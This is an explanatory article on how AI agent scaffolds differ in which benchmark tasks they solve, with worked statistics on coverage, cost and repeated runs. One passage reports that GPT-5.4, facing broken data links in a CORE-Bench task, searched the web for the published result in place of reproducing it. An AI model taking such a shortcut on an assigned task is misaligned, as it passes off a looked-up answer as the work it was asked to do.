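In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of scaffolds that score the same but solve different tasks. They studied CORE-Bench v1.1, a benchmark of 39 tasks. In each task, an agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results, such as which group has the highest median in a figure.

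The team ran each of three models in CORE-Agent, OpenCode and a third scaffold made by the model's developer. The third scaffold was Claude Code for Anthropic's Claude models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of tasks solved, with the reasoning setting in brackets.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 (off) | 32 (on) | 35 (on) | 39 |
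| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (off) | 32 (off) | 36 (adaptive) | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 (medium) | 33 (high) | 37 (medium) | 39 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks with each of CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Because the totals are equal, each scaffold solved six tasks that the other failed. Both solved the same 26 other tasks, so their union is 26 + 12 = 38. Both failed the one remaining task, which Claude Code solved, bringing the union to 39.

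(A figure caption could mean that the 12 tasks are those on which any of the three scaffolds disagreed. The union of CORE-Agent and OpenCode would then be at most 37. The paper's main text, however, attributes the 12 disagreements to these two scaffolds, and the union of all three is 39 on either reading.)

With GPT-5.4, Codex CLI solved all 20 of the tasks that CORE-Agent solved and 17 more, so CORE-Agent adds nothing to it. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks by itself, so the other two scaffolds add nothing. Which scaffolds are redundant therefore depends on the model, and evaluators can't reuse a list of redundant scaffolds from one model for another.

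### What the logs show

Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort the 56 failures by cause and to look for differences in the logs. These automatic labels can be wrong, but they suggest that the scaffolds tended to fail for different reasons. Of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, 14 came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity. OpenCode's 20 failures included nine timeouts, six problems installing required software and five cases where the agent gave up without an answer.

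One difference was whether agents ran the code and read the answer from its text output or had a model look at a rendered figure. With Opus 4.5, agents read the answer from a figure in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. With GPT-5.4, the share was 1% in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Reading a figure led to a correct answer 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when agents resorted to it after abandoning the code or giving up.

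Agents also differed in how they dealt with broken code. Codex CLI found the cause and made a targeted fix 82% of the time, and CORE-Agent did so 49% of the time. Agents succeeded in 95.2% of the 269 cases where they made a targeted fix and 67.8% of the 59 where they rewrote the code from scratch. The gap in success was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But an agent may turn to a rewrite because its run is already going badly, so part of the gap may reflect that earlier trouble.

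Two tasks illustrate how, with Opus 4.5, one scaffold can succeed where the others fail. In the first, the agent had to reproduce a benchmark score for predicting drug sensitivity. In CORE-Agent and Claude Code, it could not install a required package, replaced part of the analysis with its own version and got a wrong number. In OpenCode, it worked through the version conflicts one by one and ran the full analysis. In the second task, about the sharing of political news, the agent succeeded only in CORE-Agent, where it disabled the unavailable packages and ran just the part of the code that produced the figure. In Claude Code, it spent most of its 262 messages on installing packages and ran out of time after working out the correct answer.

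The second example also shows a flaw in the comparison, which gave CORE-Agent five hours per task and one retry but the other scaffolds 45 minutes and three retries. Claude Code would probably have passed with more time. Some differences come from the set-up rather than the scaffold's design. In one CORE-Agent run, the links to the data led to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result instead and submitted the wrong value. Opus 4.6 also found broken links on the same task, but it repaired them and passed.

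A model keeps some habits across scaffolds. On the drug-sensitivity task, Opus 4.6 computed the exact value in all three scaffolds but submitted the rounded number from the figure each time. Habits like this create redundancy that changing the scaffold may not remove.

Reasoning settings are another confound. Opus 4.5 scored 32 in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it used reasoning only in OpenCode, so the scaffold may not be responsible for all 12 differences between the runs. Scores can also differ greatly between versions of the same scaffold. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one, where it issued a third fewer commands.

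The remaining explanation for the disagreements is chance. The scaffold comparison used one run per task, and the team repeated runs only for Codex CLI. If Opus 4.5 had an 82% chance of passing each task in either scaffold, two runs would disagree on about 11.5 of the 39 tasks on average. They disagreed on 12, so the disagreement count alone is no evidence that the two scaffolds suit different tasks. The GPT-5.4 result is much harder to attribute to chance. CORE-Agent and Codex CLI used the same reasoning setting, and all 17 of their disagreements favoured Codex CLI. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur about once in 65,000 comparisons.

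## Choosing a subset of scaffolds: greedy and exact search

The four Cybench scaffolds cost $8,841 to run on 33 challenges. An evaluator who plans to test another model, or the same model on many more tasks, may want to keep only two or three of the scaffolds. The problem is then to choose the k scaffolds whose solve sets have the largest union, which computer scientists call the *maximum coverage* problem.

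Taking the k highest-scoring scaffolds doesn't always work. On Cybench, the top three miss the challenge that only the lowest-scoring scaffold, CAI, solved.

### Greedy selection

*Greedy selection* builds the subset one scaffold at a time:

1. Start with an empty subset.
2. Calculate the marginal gain of each scaffold outside the subset.
3. Add the scaffold with the largest marginal gain. If several tie, add the cheapest.
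4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset has k scaffolds or no remaining scaffold would add a task.

On Cybench, Claude Code and Codex tie at 15 challenges, and the evaluator adds Codex first because it is cheaper. The evaluator then has to recalculate how many challenges each remaining scaffold would add, since GCAI's gain has dropped from ten to zero. Claude Code and CAI would now add one challenge each. The evaluator adds CAI next because it is cheaper, which brings the union to 16. Claude Code brings it to 17, and GCAI adds nothing. The coverage curve for one to four scaffolds is therefore 15, 16, 17, 17.

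The gains along such a curve can never grow. Suppose subset B contains every scaffold in subset A, and perhaps others. If scaffold i adds a task to B, then no scaffold in B solved that task. No scaffold in A solved it either, so i would add the same task to A. The gain from adding i to A is therefore at least as large as the gain from adding it to B:

U(A ∪ {i}) − U(A) ≥ U(B ∪ {i}) − U(B)

A function with this property is *submodular*. The property holds here because the solve table is fixed, so adding a scaffold to the subset adds a column of results without changing the others. If the scaffolds exchanged findings during their runs, adding one could change what the others solved, and the inequality could fail.

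Greedy selection comes with a guarantee, and Feige gives a short proof in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998). Suppose the best possible subset of k scaffolds covers M tasks, and greedy selection has covered G tasks so far. The best subset then covers at least M − G tasks that greedy selection has not reached. Only k scaffolds share those tasks, so at least one of them would add (M − G)/k tasks or more. Greedy selection always takes the largest gain available, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, it has covered at least

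[1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × M

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the best possible coverage for two scaffolds and 70% for three. As k grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, credit the bound to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, who published it in 1978 for all submodular functions that never decrease as the subset grows. It therefore also holds if an evaluator gives some tasks more weight than others.

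Feige proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin on every instance unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.) Trying every group of k sets takes time that grows roughly as the input size raised to a power proportional to k. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (Manurangsi, 2019) shows, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that any algorithm that beats 1 − 1/e by a fixed margin also needs an exponent that grows in proportion to k.

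### Checking every subset

Those hardness results matter little for a typical scaffold pool, because the pool is small. A pool of n scaffolds has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 15 for four scaffolds, 1,023 for ten and about a million for twenty. Checking a subset only requires merging its columns in the solve table, and an ordinary laptop can do that a million times quickly. Running twenty scaffolds on a benchmark takes far more compute than searching the results.

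Greedy selection becomes useful when the pool includes hundreds of versions and settings. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five configurations out of 200, whereas greedy selection needs only 990 counts.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used exact search on Cybench, although they called it greedy. They checked all 15 subsets and reported the largest union at each size. Greedy search gives the same curve on their main results. However, three pairs tie at 16 challenges (Codex with Claude Code, Codex with CAI, and Claude Code with CAI), and the paper presents only the first as optimal.

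An appendix to the same paper shows how greedy selection can fail. It lists the union coverage of each of the 15 subsets, but these figures contradict the paper's main results, so they serve here only as a numerical example. Individually, Codex covers 20 challenges, CAI 19, Claude Code 18 and GCAI 17.

| Size | Greedy subset | Union | Best subset | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Codex | 20 | Codex | 20 |
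| 2 | Codex, CAI | 26 | CAI with either GCAI or Claude Code | 27 |
| 3 | Codex, CAI, GCAI | 28 | CAI, GCAI, Claude Code | 29 |
| 4 | All four | 29 | All four | 29 |

Greedy selection adds Codex first because it has the largest solve set in this table, and cannot remove it later. But the other three scaffolds together solve everything Codex solves, and neither the best pairs nor the best triple contains it. A simple fix is to try swapping each chosen scaffold for one outside the subset after the greedy steps finish. Here, replacing Codex with Claude Code gives the best result at both sizes.

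Even without the repair, greedy selection covers only one challenge fewer than the best subset at each of these sizes. It reaches 96% of the best pair's coverage and 97% of the best triple's, well above the guarantee. For small pools, the guarantee is also stronger than the general formula gives. Any two sets of three scaffolds chosen from four share at least two scaffolds, which limits how much their unions can differ. Laitila and Moilanen use such overlaps to raise the guarantee for choosing three out of four from 70% to 78%.

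### Choosing components inside one scaffold

A developer can't use the same method to decide which features a scaffold should have, because features such as a memory or a planning instruction don't have columns of their own in a solve table. They all act on the same run, so adding one can make the model fail a task that it solved before.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. Each component was a block of text in the model's instructions. The tests used Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Over ten repeats, tools alone averaged 0.233 and all five components together averaged 0.177. The union of solve sets, by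 contrast, cannot shrink when scaffolds are added to the subset.

Liu also tested for submodularity by comparing a component's gain in a small combination with its gain in a larger one that includes the small one. There are 325 such comparisons among the five components. In 183 of them (56%), the component gained more in the larger combination, which violates submodularity. Sometimes the effect changed direction. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised it by 0.094.

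The count of 183 violations is weaker evidence against submodularity than it looks. All 325 comparisons reuse the same 32 scores, and Liu's 95% interval for the violation rate runs from 43% to 66%. A model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount explains 92% of the variation in the scores. If components worked exactly that way, their true gains would be equal in small and large combinations, and measurement noise alone would produce violations in about half of the comparisons. Liu puts more weight on the ratio between the two gains, which had a median of 0.52, while submodularity requires at least 1. But none of the 20 largest violations is statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons.

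The study also reports that greedy selection fails on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the text, adding any single component to tools lowers the score, so the search stops at 22% accuracy and misses the best combination, which reaches 43%. The paper's table contradicts this. It lists tools with reflection at 33%, and adding structured reasoning to that pair gives the 43% combination, so greedy selection could have found it. On HotpotQA, greedy selection also finds the best recorded score with both the 8B model and Llama 3.1 70B. The experiment therefore doesn't show that greedy selection performs badly in practice. But components did interfere with each other, at least in small models, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to selecting them. The interference seems to fade in stronger models, since tools alone and all five components scored almost the same with Claude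 Haiku 4.5.

Choosing components also requires running more configurations than choosing scaffolds. An evaluator with ten finished scaffolds runs ten configurations and can then calculate the union of every subset. A developer with ten optional components would have to run 1,024 configurations to learn how every combination performs.

### Cost on Cybench

Counting scaffolds ignores their differences in cost. On Cybench, Claude Code cost $5,122, Codex $1,713, GCAI $1,279 and CAI $727. The table uses the paper's main results and lists all 15 subsets from cheapest to most expensive. The subsets in bold form the *cost frontier*, meaning each covers more challenges than every cheaper subset.

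| Subset | Cost | Union |
|---|---|---|
| **CAI** | **$727** | **7** |
| **GCAI** | **$1,279** | **10** |
| **Codex** | **$1,713** | **15** |
| GCAI, CAI | $2,006 | 13 |
| **Codex, CAI** | **$2,440** | **16** |
| Codex, GCAI | $2,992 | 15 |
| Codex, GCAI, CAI | $3,719 | 16 |
| Claude Code | $5,122 | 15 |
| Claude Code, CAI | $5,849 | 16 |
| Claude Code, GCAI | $6,401 | 15 |
| Claude Code, Codex | $6,835 | 16 |
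| Claude Code, GCAI, CAI | $7,128 | 16 |
| **Claude Code, Codex, CAI** | **$7,562** | **17** |
| Claude Code, Codex, GCAI | $8,114 | 16 |
| All four | $8,841 | 17 |

Codex and CAI cover 16 challenges for $2,440. The pair that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues selected, Codex and Claude Code, covers the same number for $6,835. To save money, the paper also recommends running the scaffolds one after another, starting with Codex, then Claude Code, then CAI. Running CAI before Claude Code covers the same 17 challenges at the same total cost, but an evaluator who stops after two scaffolds still covers 16 and spends much less.

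The cost of solving another challenge rises steeply along the frontier. Moving from GCAI to Codex adds five challenges for $434, or about $87 each. Adding CAI to Codex adds one more for $727. The seventeenth challenge requires Claude Code and costs $5,122, about two thirds of the total cost of the three scaffolds. That may be worth paying to learn whether a model can carry out a particular attack at all, but it is harder to justify for comparing two models' overall scores.

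Mistral Vibe, the fifth scaffold, cost $970 and solved one challenge that none of the other four did. Codex, CAI and Mistral Vibe together therefore cover at least 17 challenges for $3,410, less than half the cost of the best triple without Mistral Vibe. Adding it changes the cost frontier, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who report these figures, write that it does not. Mistral Vibe also solved as many challenges as GCAI for $309 less.

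With a fixed budget, repeatedly adding the affordable scaffold with the most new solves per dollar can produce a much worse subset than the budget allows. Suppose an evaluator has $2,000 to spend on the four original scaffolds. The rule picks CAI first because it has the lowest cost per solve, at $104. That leaves $1,273, which isn't enough for the cheapest remaining scaffold, GCAI, at $1,279. The evaluator ends up with seven solved challenges, while Codex alone would have solved 15 for $1,713. Checking every subset that fits the budget avoids this mistake.

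Evaluators who need only the union can save money by skipping tasks that an earlier scaffold has solved. The saving tends to be modest because unsolved tasks take up most of the running time. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the four scaffolds side by side and stopped each challenge at the first flag, solved challenges took 5.7 minutes on average and unsolved ones 83.8 minutes. This cost $7,322, 17% less than the separate runs. Stopping early also leaves empty cells in the solve table, so evaluators cannot calculate how much the scaffolds overlap or which solves are exclusive to one scaffold.

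### Cost differences elsewhere

Scaffolds can differ much more in tokens used per solved task than in score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds. Each combination of model and scaffold made one attempt at each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a command-line benchmark. For each combination, Vats and Golev divided the total tokens used, including those spent on failures, by the number of tasks solved.

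| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, the pass rates differ by at most eight percentage points. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain most of these differences. The token counts differ by a factor of about 40. Pass rates alone give no reason to prefer OpenHands-SDK to OpenCode, but OpenCode used 36% more tokens per solved task with Qwen and 83% more with MiniMax.

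However, the factor of 40 is probably too high. Vats and Golev added up input, output and reused (cached) tokens for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, but Goose reported only a single total. With Qwen, that total is about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for a scaffold that sends the model its instructions, its tool descriptions and the record of the run at every turn. In tests by Liu and Han, even the very small mini-SWE-agent sent about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, before any record of the work. Goose's total may therefore leave out most of the text it resends. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because it uses totals, but the totals are comparable only if all three count the same things. The comparison between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode doesn't have this problem.

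Cost rankings also change with the model. Liu and Han compared the cost of three scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per task than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of its 90 runs and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

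A lightweight scaffold doesn't always use fewer tokens. Mini-SWE-agent sends far less fixed text per step than Claude Code, which sends 16,600 tokens of it. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104, its record grew with every step, and it used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

Token counts only roughly predict cost, because providers often charge less for input they have recently processed. In Liu and Han's study, GLM-5.3-Flash's provider charged 29% of the normal price for such input, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's charged 3%. The Cybench costs for Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe match a flat rate of $5 per million tokens, with no such discount. At another provider's prices, the last Cybench challenge might cost much less than $5,122. Evaluators should therefore publish dollar costs along with separate counts of new input, reused input and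 output tokens, so that others can recalculate the frontier.

### Testing the choice on other tasks

A subset's union correctly counts the tasks its scaffolds solved in the recorded runs, but it tends to overestimate their coverage of new tasks, because the search favours scaffolds that were lucky on the tasks used for choosing. If five scaffolds are equally good and each has an even chance of passing each of 40 tasks, the highest of the five scores will average about 59%, but the winning scaffold will average only 50% on new tasks. Comparing more subsets makes a lucky result more likely. Ten scaffolds form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and one of these will probably look good by chance.

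Exclusive solves are especially prone to this problem, and they often determine which scaffold is worth adding. Liu and Han ran two Qwen models twice in each of three scaffolds on their 45 hard tasks. When two scaffolds disagreed on a task in both runs, the same scaffold won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in seven. A scaffold chosen for the tasks it alone had solved in the first run would have had no reliable advantage on them in the second.

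Specialities identified only after the results are in deserve the same suspicion. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenHands-SDK passed 69% of the runs that involved writing a new program, while Goose and OpenCode each passed 38%. This gap is weak evidence for including OpenHands-SDK for that kind of work, because it comes from only eight tasks with two models, or 11 passes out of 16 against six each for Goose and OpenCode. It is also the most striking gap among eight categories, and the largest of several noisy gaps usually shrinks when remeasured.

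The standard correction is to choose the subset of scaffolds using some of the tasks and score it on the rest, the *held-out tasks*. When there are too few tasks to hold many out, evaluators can use *cross-validation*. They divide the tasks into several groups, hold out each group in turn, choose a subset using the other groups and add up the held-out results. The chosen subset may differ between rounds, so the final score measures the selection method rather than any one subset.

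Cybench has only 33 challenges, so the evaluator can hold out each one in turn, find the best pair of scaffolds on the other 32, and check whether that pair solved the held-out challenge. Codex and Claude Code have 14 solves in common, and every leading pair includes at least one of these two scaffolds, so those 14 challenges always count as solved. The three challenges that only one scaffold solved never count; for example, when the evaluator holds out the one that only CAI solved, the best pair is Codex and Claude Code, and neither solved it. The held-out score is therefore 14 of 33, compared with 16 when the evaluator chooses and scores the pair on the same challenges.

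This method overstates the correction here, because leaving out a challenge that only one scaffold solved always breaks the three-way tie in favour of the pair that missed it. Still, a single challenge can change which pair ranks first, so cost is a better reason than coverage for choosing among the three.

Related tasks should stay on the same side of the split. CyberGym, for example, often includes several vulnerabilities from the same project. If some of these were used to choose scaffolds and others were held out, the held-out results would overstate how well a scaffold suited to that project performs on new projects.

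For a large evaluation, a pilot can provide the split at no extra cost. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 tasks with the same cost per task as the Cybench challenges. Running all four scaffolds on every task would cost about $268,000. Running all four on a random 200 tasks and then only Codex and CAI on the other 800 would cost about $113,000. The results on those 800 would give an unbiased score for the chosen pair. The evaluator should repeat the pilot for each new model.

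## Do different scaffolds add more than repeated runs?

A pool of four scaffolds gets four attempts at every task. When results vary by chance, any agent solves more tasks in four attempts than in one, so a union score above the best single scaffold's score does not prove that the scaffolds have different strengths. The fair comparison for a pool of k scaffolds is k runs of one scaffold.

### What repetition alone would add

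Pass@k measures that rival. If a scaffold passes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Evaluators don't know p, and putting the observed share of passes in its place gives too low an answer on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced the usual correction in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It takes n runs of which c passed, where n is at least k, and counts the groups of k runs that contain no pass:

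pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose 3 of 10 runs passed and k is 4. The ten runs form 210 groups of four, and 35 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. The uncorrected formula gives 76%. To score a whole benchmark, evaluators average the estimates over its tasks.

For a pool, let pₜ₁, pₜ₂ and so on be the chances that scaffolds 1, 2, … pass task t in one run. The pool misses the task only if every scaffold misses it, so the expected union is the sum over all tasks of

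1 − (1 − pₜ₁)(1 − pₜ₂) … (1 − pₜₖ)

If the k chances are equal, this expression equals pass@k. A pool of k identical scaffolds under different names would therefore have the same expected union as k runs of one of them.

A pool of identical copies would have exclusive solves too. Suppose four identical copies each have an even chance of solving each of twelve tasks. The chance that exactly one copy solves a given task is 4 × (1/2)⁴, or one in four, so the pool will have three exclusive solves on average. These could make the identical copies seem to have different specialities. The Cybench runs also had three exclusive solves, among the 13 challenges that some of the four scaffolds solved and others did not.

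### When mixing beats repeating

One run each of scaffolds A and B can together solve more or fewer tasks than two runs of the better scaffold, depending on how each scaffold's chance of success varies from task to task. Two invented cases illustrate both outcomes.

| Chance of passing in one run | Two runs of A | Two runs of B | One run of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: A 60%, B 20% | 84% | 36% | 68% |
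| Half the tasks: A 90%, B 10%; other half: A 10%, B 90% | 59% | 59% | 91% |

In the top row, A is simply stronger than B, so replacing A's second run with a run of B wastes an attempt. In the bottom row, the scaffolds have equal scores but suit different tasks. A second run of A mostly solves the same tasks again, while B solves nearly every task that A misses.

Mixing has one general guarantee. Let a and b be the chances that A and B miss a particular task. Two runs of A both miss it with probability a², two runs of B with probability b², and one run of each with probability ab. Because (a − b)² can't be negative,

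ab ≤ (a² + b²) / 2

The mixed pair therefore misses the task no more often than the average of the two repeated pairs. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the expected union. The mixed pair's advantage over that average is (a − b)²/2 per task, which is 8 points in the top row and 32 in the bottom row. The result extends to k scaffolds because the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean.

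An evaluator who doesn't know which scaffold is stronger can run each once to avoid using both runs on the weaker one. In the top row, the mixed pair covers 68%, while choosing one scaffold at random and running it twice covers 60% on average. But mixing can still cover less than two runs of the better scaffold, as it does in that row. The mixed pair covers more than two runs of A only if B does better than A on the tasks that A tends to miss, by enough to make up for any tasks on which B is worse.

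Given this guarantee, a pool should beat the average of its members' reruns even if the scaffolds differ only in overall strength. An experiment is evidence that the scaffolds suit different tasks only if the pool beats reruns of its best member.

### Ten agents against ten runs

In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the main comparison between different scaffolds and repeated runs with equal numbers of attempts. They took the patches that ten coding agents had submitted to the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Lite, the set of 300 software issues that Hao and colleagues also used. They also ran three open-source agents, Agentless, Aider and Moatless, ten times each with unchanged settings. The paper's main purpose was to test a language model that picks the best patch from several candidates.

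| | Union, 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Average score | Solved in all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different agents | 26.7% | 36.3% | 48.3% | 54.3% | 26.6% | 4.7% |
| Agentless, repeated | 20.3% | 24.7% | 31.3% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| Aider, repeated | 22.3% | 27.0% | 35.3% | 38.0% | 21.7% | 10.7% |
| Moatless, repeated | 14.0% | 21.3% | 30.3% | 35.3% | 15.9% | 1.0% |

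The ten different agents covered 16 points more than ten runs of Aider, the best of the three repeated agents. The first two agents alone covered more than ten runs of Agentless or Moatless. The last column shows that the ten agents also solved about half as many issues in common as ten runs of Agentless did, even though their average score was higher.

Zhang and colleagues say that the ratio of the union to the average score is also higher when the agents differ. Their figures for Moatless contradict this, since its union was 2.2 times its average score, compared with 2.0 times for the ten agents. But a high ratio is easier to reach when the average score is low. The ten agents together solved 38% of the issues that an average attempt failed, while the reruns solved between 18% and 23%.

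Two differences between the groups make the comparison less decisive. One is that the ten agents did not share a model. About half used GPT-4o alone, but CodeR used an older GPT-4 model, OpenDevin used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Aider combined GPT-4o with Claude 3 Opus. The paper lists the models behind IBM's and Amazon's agents as unknown. Some of the extra coverage must therefore come from the models, and the experiment can't separate their contribution from the scaffolds'.

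Both agents also scored lower in the reruns than on the leaderboard. Agentless averaged 20.4% in the reruns, compared with 27.3% on the leaderboard, and Aider averaged 21.7%, compared with 26.3%. If they had started from their leaderboard scores and improved by the same factor as in the reruns, each would have reached about 46%. That is still eight points below the ten agents, and it is probably an overestimate because relative gains usually shrink as scores rise.

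*Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, examines four open-source agents more closely. Together they solved 137 issues, while the best one solved 82. In the earlier version, four runs of a single agent had solved between 85 and 97. The scaffolds' designs may explain some of the differences. Moatless was the only one of the four that searched the code by meaning as well as by exact text or structure. On one issue in the mathematics library SymPy, it found the faulty file and the other three did not. However, only one patch was recorded per agent, so the example doesn't show how often the others would have found the file on another try.

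### One model in several scaffolds

The five SWE-bench Lite scaffolds in *ReCreate* all used GPT-4o, which avoids the problem of mixed models. The best one solved 147 issues, and the other four solved 37 that it missed. Hao and colleagues interpret the small overlap as evidence that scaffolds route the model "to different solvable regions". They had no reruns for comparison, but Zhang and colleagues reran scaffolds on the same 300 issues, enough times to count the issues solved in five attempts. Four more runs of the same scaffold solved 33 issues that the first run missed for Agentless, 39 for Aider and 49 for Moatless.

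Repeated runs can therefore produce a gain as large as the 37 issues. The comparison is rough, because the best GPT-4o scaffold had already solved more than twice as many issues as any of those first runs, and the remaining issues were probably harder. Still, the 37 extra solves need not come from the scaffolds' different designs. Running the best scaffold five times would have shown whether different scaffolds add more than repeated runs.

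Reruns can add a lot on newer benchmarks too. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents that build and repair visual software while operating a computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 tasks in the Game category on its first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. If the same increase had come from pooling three scaffolds, it would have looked like strong evidence that the scaffolds complement each other.

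*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing security flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 198 tasks at least once, the most of any agent. The three leading agents together solved 226, but they had twelve attempts per task between them, while Claude had four. The three agents also used different models, and a refusal by a model's provider counted as a failure, so differences between companies' safety filters may account for part of the gain.

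Claude solved about 168 tasks in one attempt and 198 in four. To match the pool, it would have to solve 28 of the 52 tasks it failed all four times in eight more attempts. Gains from repetition usually shrink, so this seems unlikely, but four attempts per task are too few to rule it out.

Agents also differ in how much they gain from repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, more than any other agent, and passed some but not all attempts on 44. Claude had mixed results on 66 tasks, so it gained more from retries.

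Running a scaffold very many times on each task shows more clearly what repetition can't achieve. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, ran the same model in two scaffolds, an original and a version that a coding agent had optimised, up to 128 times each per task. One test used OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B on 100 tasks from LawBench, where the model predicts the charges in a legal case. These tasks have a fixed input, so the scaffold affects only what the model reads before it answers. The optimised scaffold raised pass@1 by 25 points but pass@64 by only 3.

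Over 64 runs, the original scaffold solved 53 tasks and the optimised version solved 56, with 49 in common. So most of the large single-run gain came from tasks that the original would also have solved with enough retries. Even the 11 tasks that only one scaffold solved may not be beyond the other, because a scaffold with a 2% chance of solving a task on each run would still fail all 64 runs about 27% of the time.

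One HotpotQA question, about who produced the film *Blow Out*, shows a difference between scaffolds that reruns would not remove. Both scaffolds used Qwen3-8B. The original scaffold used its second search to restate the question, and in 128 runs it never retrieved the article about the producer, George Litto. The optimised scaffold searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. The model could use the article when it had it, so the original scaffold's failure was in retrieval.

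Examples like this don't always add up to a large gain across a benchmark. On the hard HotpotQA questions, the original scaffold reached 70.7% at pass@128, and two optimised versions reached 70.7% and 73.2%. On the hard tasks of AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps over many turns, the original reached 82.5%, and the optimised versions reached 88.9% and 92.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that scaffolds can help more when the model's actions determine what input it gets next.

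### The Cybench runs again

The Cybench study kept the model fixed but ran each scaffold only once per challenge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning a single scaffold might solve some of the challenges that only another scaffold had solved. Their other results make this quite likely.

In their second round, with the four scaffolds side by side and not communicating, the total stayed at 17 because a new solve, ezmaze, replaced Codex's exclusive solve, noisier_crc. (Another passage implies that Claude Code's exclusive solve also went unsolved this time, but that doesn't fit the reported total.)

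The two rounds together cover at least 18 challenges, so a second round with the same four scaffolds added at least one to the original 17. The fifth scaffold, Mistral Vibe, also added one. These totals are no evidence that a new scaffold adds more than another attempt with the old ones.

In an appendix that compares alias2-mini with other models, alias2-mini solved 16 of the 33 challenges in three attempts each, as many as the best pair of scaffolds and one fewer than all four combined. This is only a rough indication of what repetition can do, because the limits differed from those in the main runs. Each challenge was limited to 245 minutes, 300 interactions and $40. Most challenges therefore had more time than in the main runs, but the spending limit was well below the $155 per challenge that Claude Code had spent on average.

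The comparison is less favorable to the pool once cost is included. One Claude Code pass through the suite cost as much as three Codex passes. (The paper's per-challenge costs put the ratio nearer two, but the authors call the totals definitive.) Five Codex passes would have cost $8,565, slightly less than the $8,841 for one pass with each of the four scaffolds. To tie with the pool, the four extra passes would need to raise Codex from 15 solves to 17. If Codex has a 20% chance of solving a challenge in one run, it has about a two-thirds chance of solving it at least once in five runs.

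The record does contain evidence that the scaffolds differ in strength. Claude Code and CAI had different results on ten challenges, and Claude Code did better on nine of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But if Claude Code is stronger, that is a reason to repeat Claude Code. The reason to add CAI is the tenth challenge, which CAI solved in its only independent run.

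### Do scaffolds suit particular tasks?

Some statistical models of agent scores assume that scaffolds differ only in strength. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each model one ability score, each scaffold another, and each task a difficulty score. The chance of a pass is

P(pass) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

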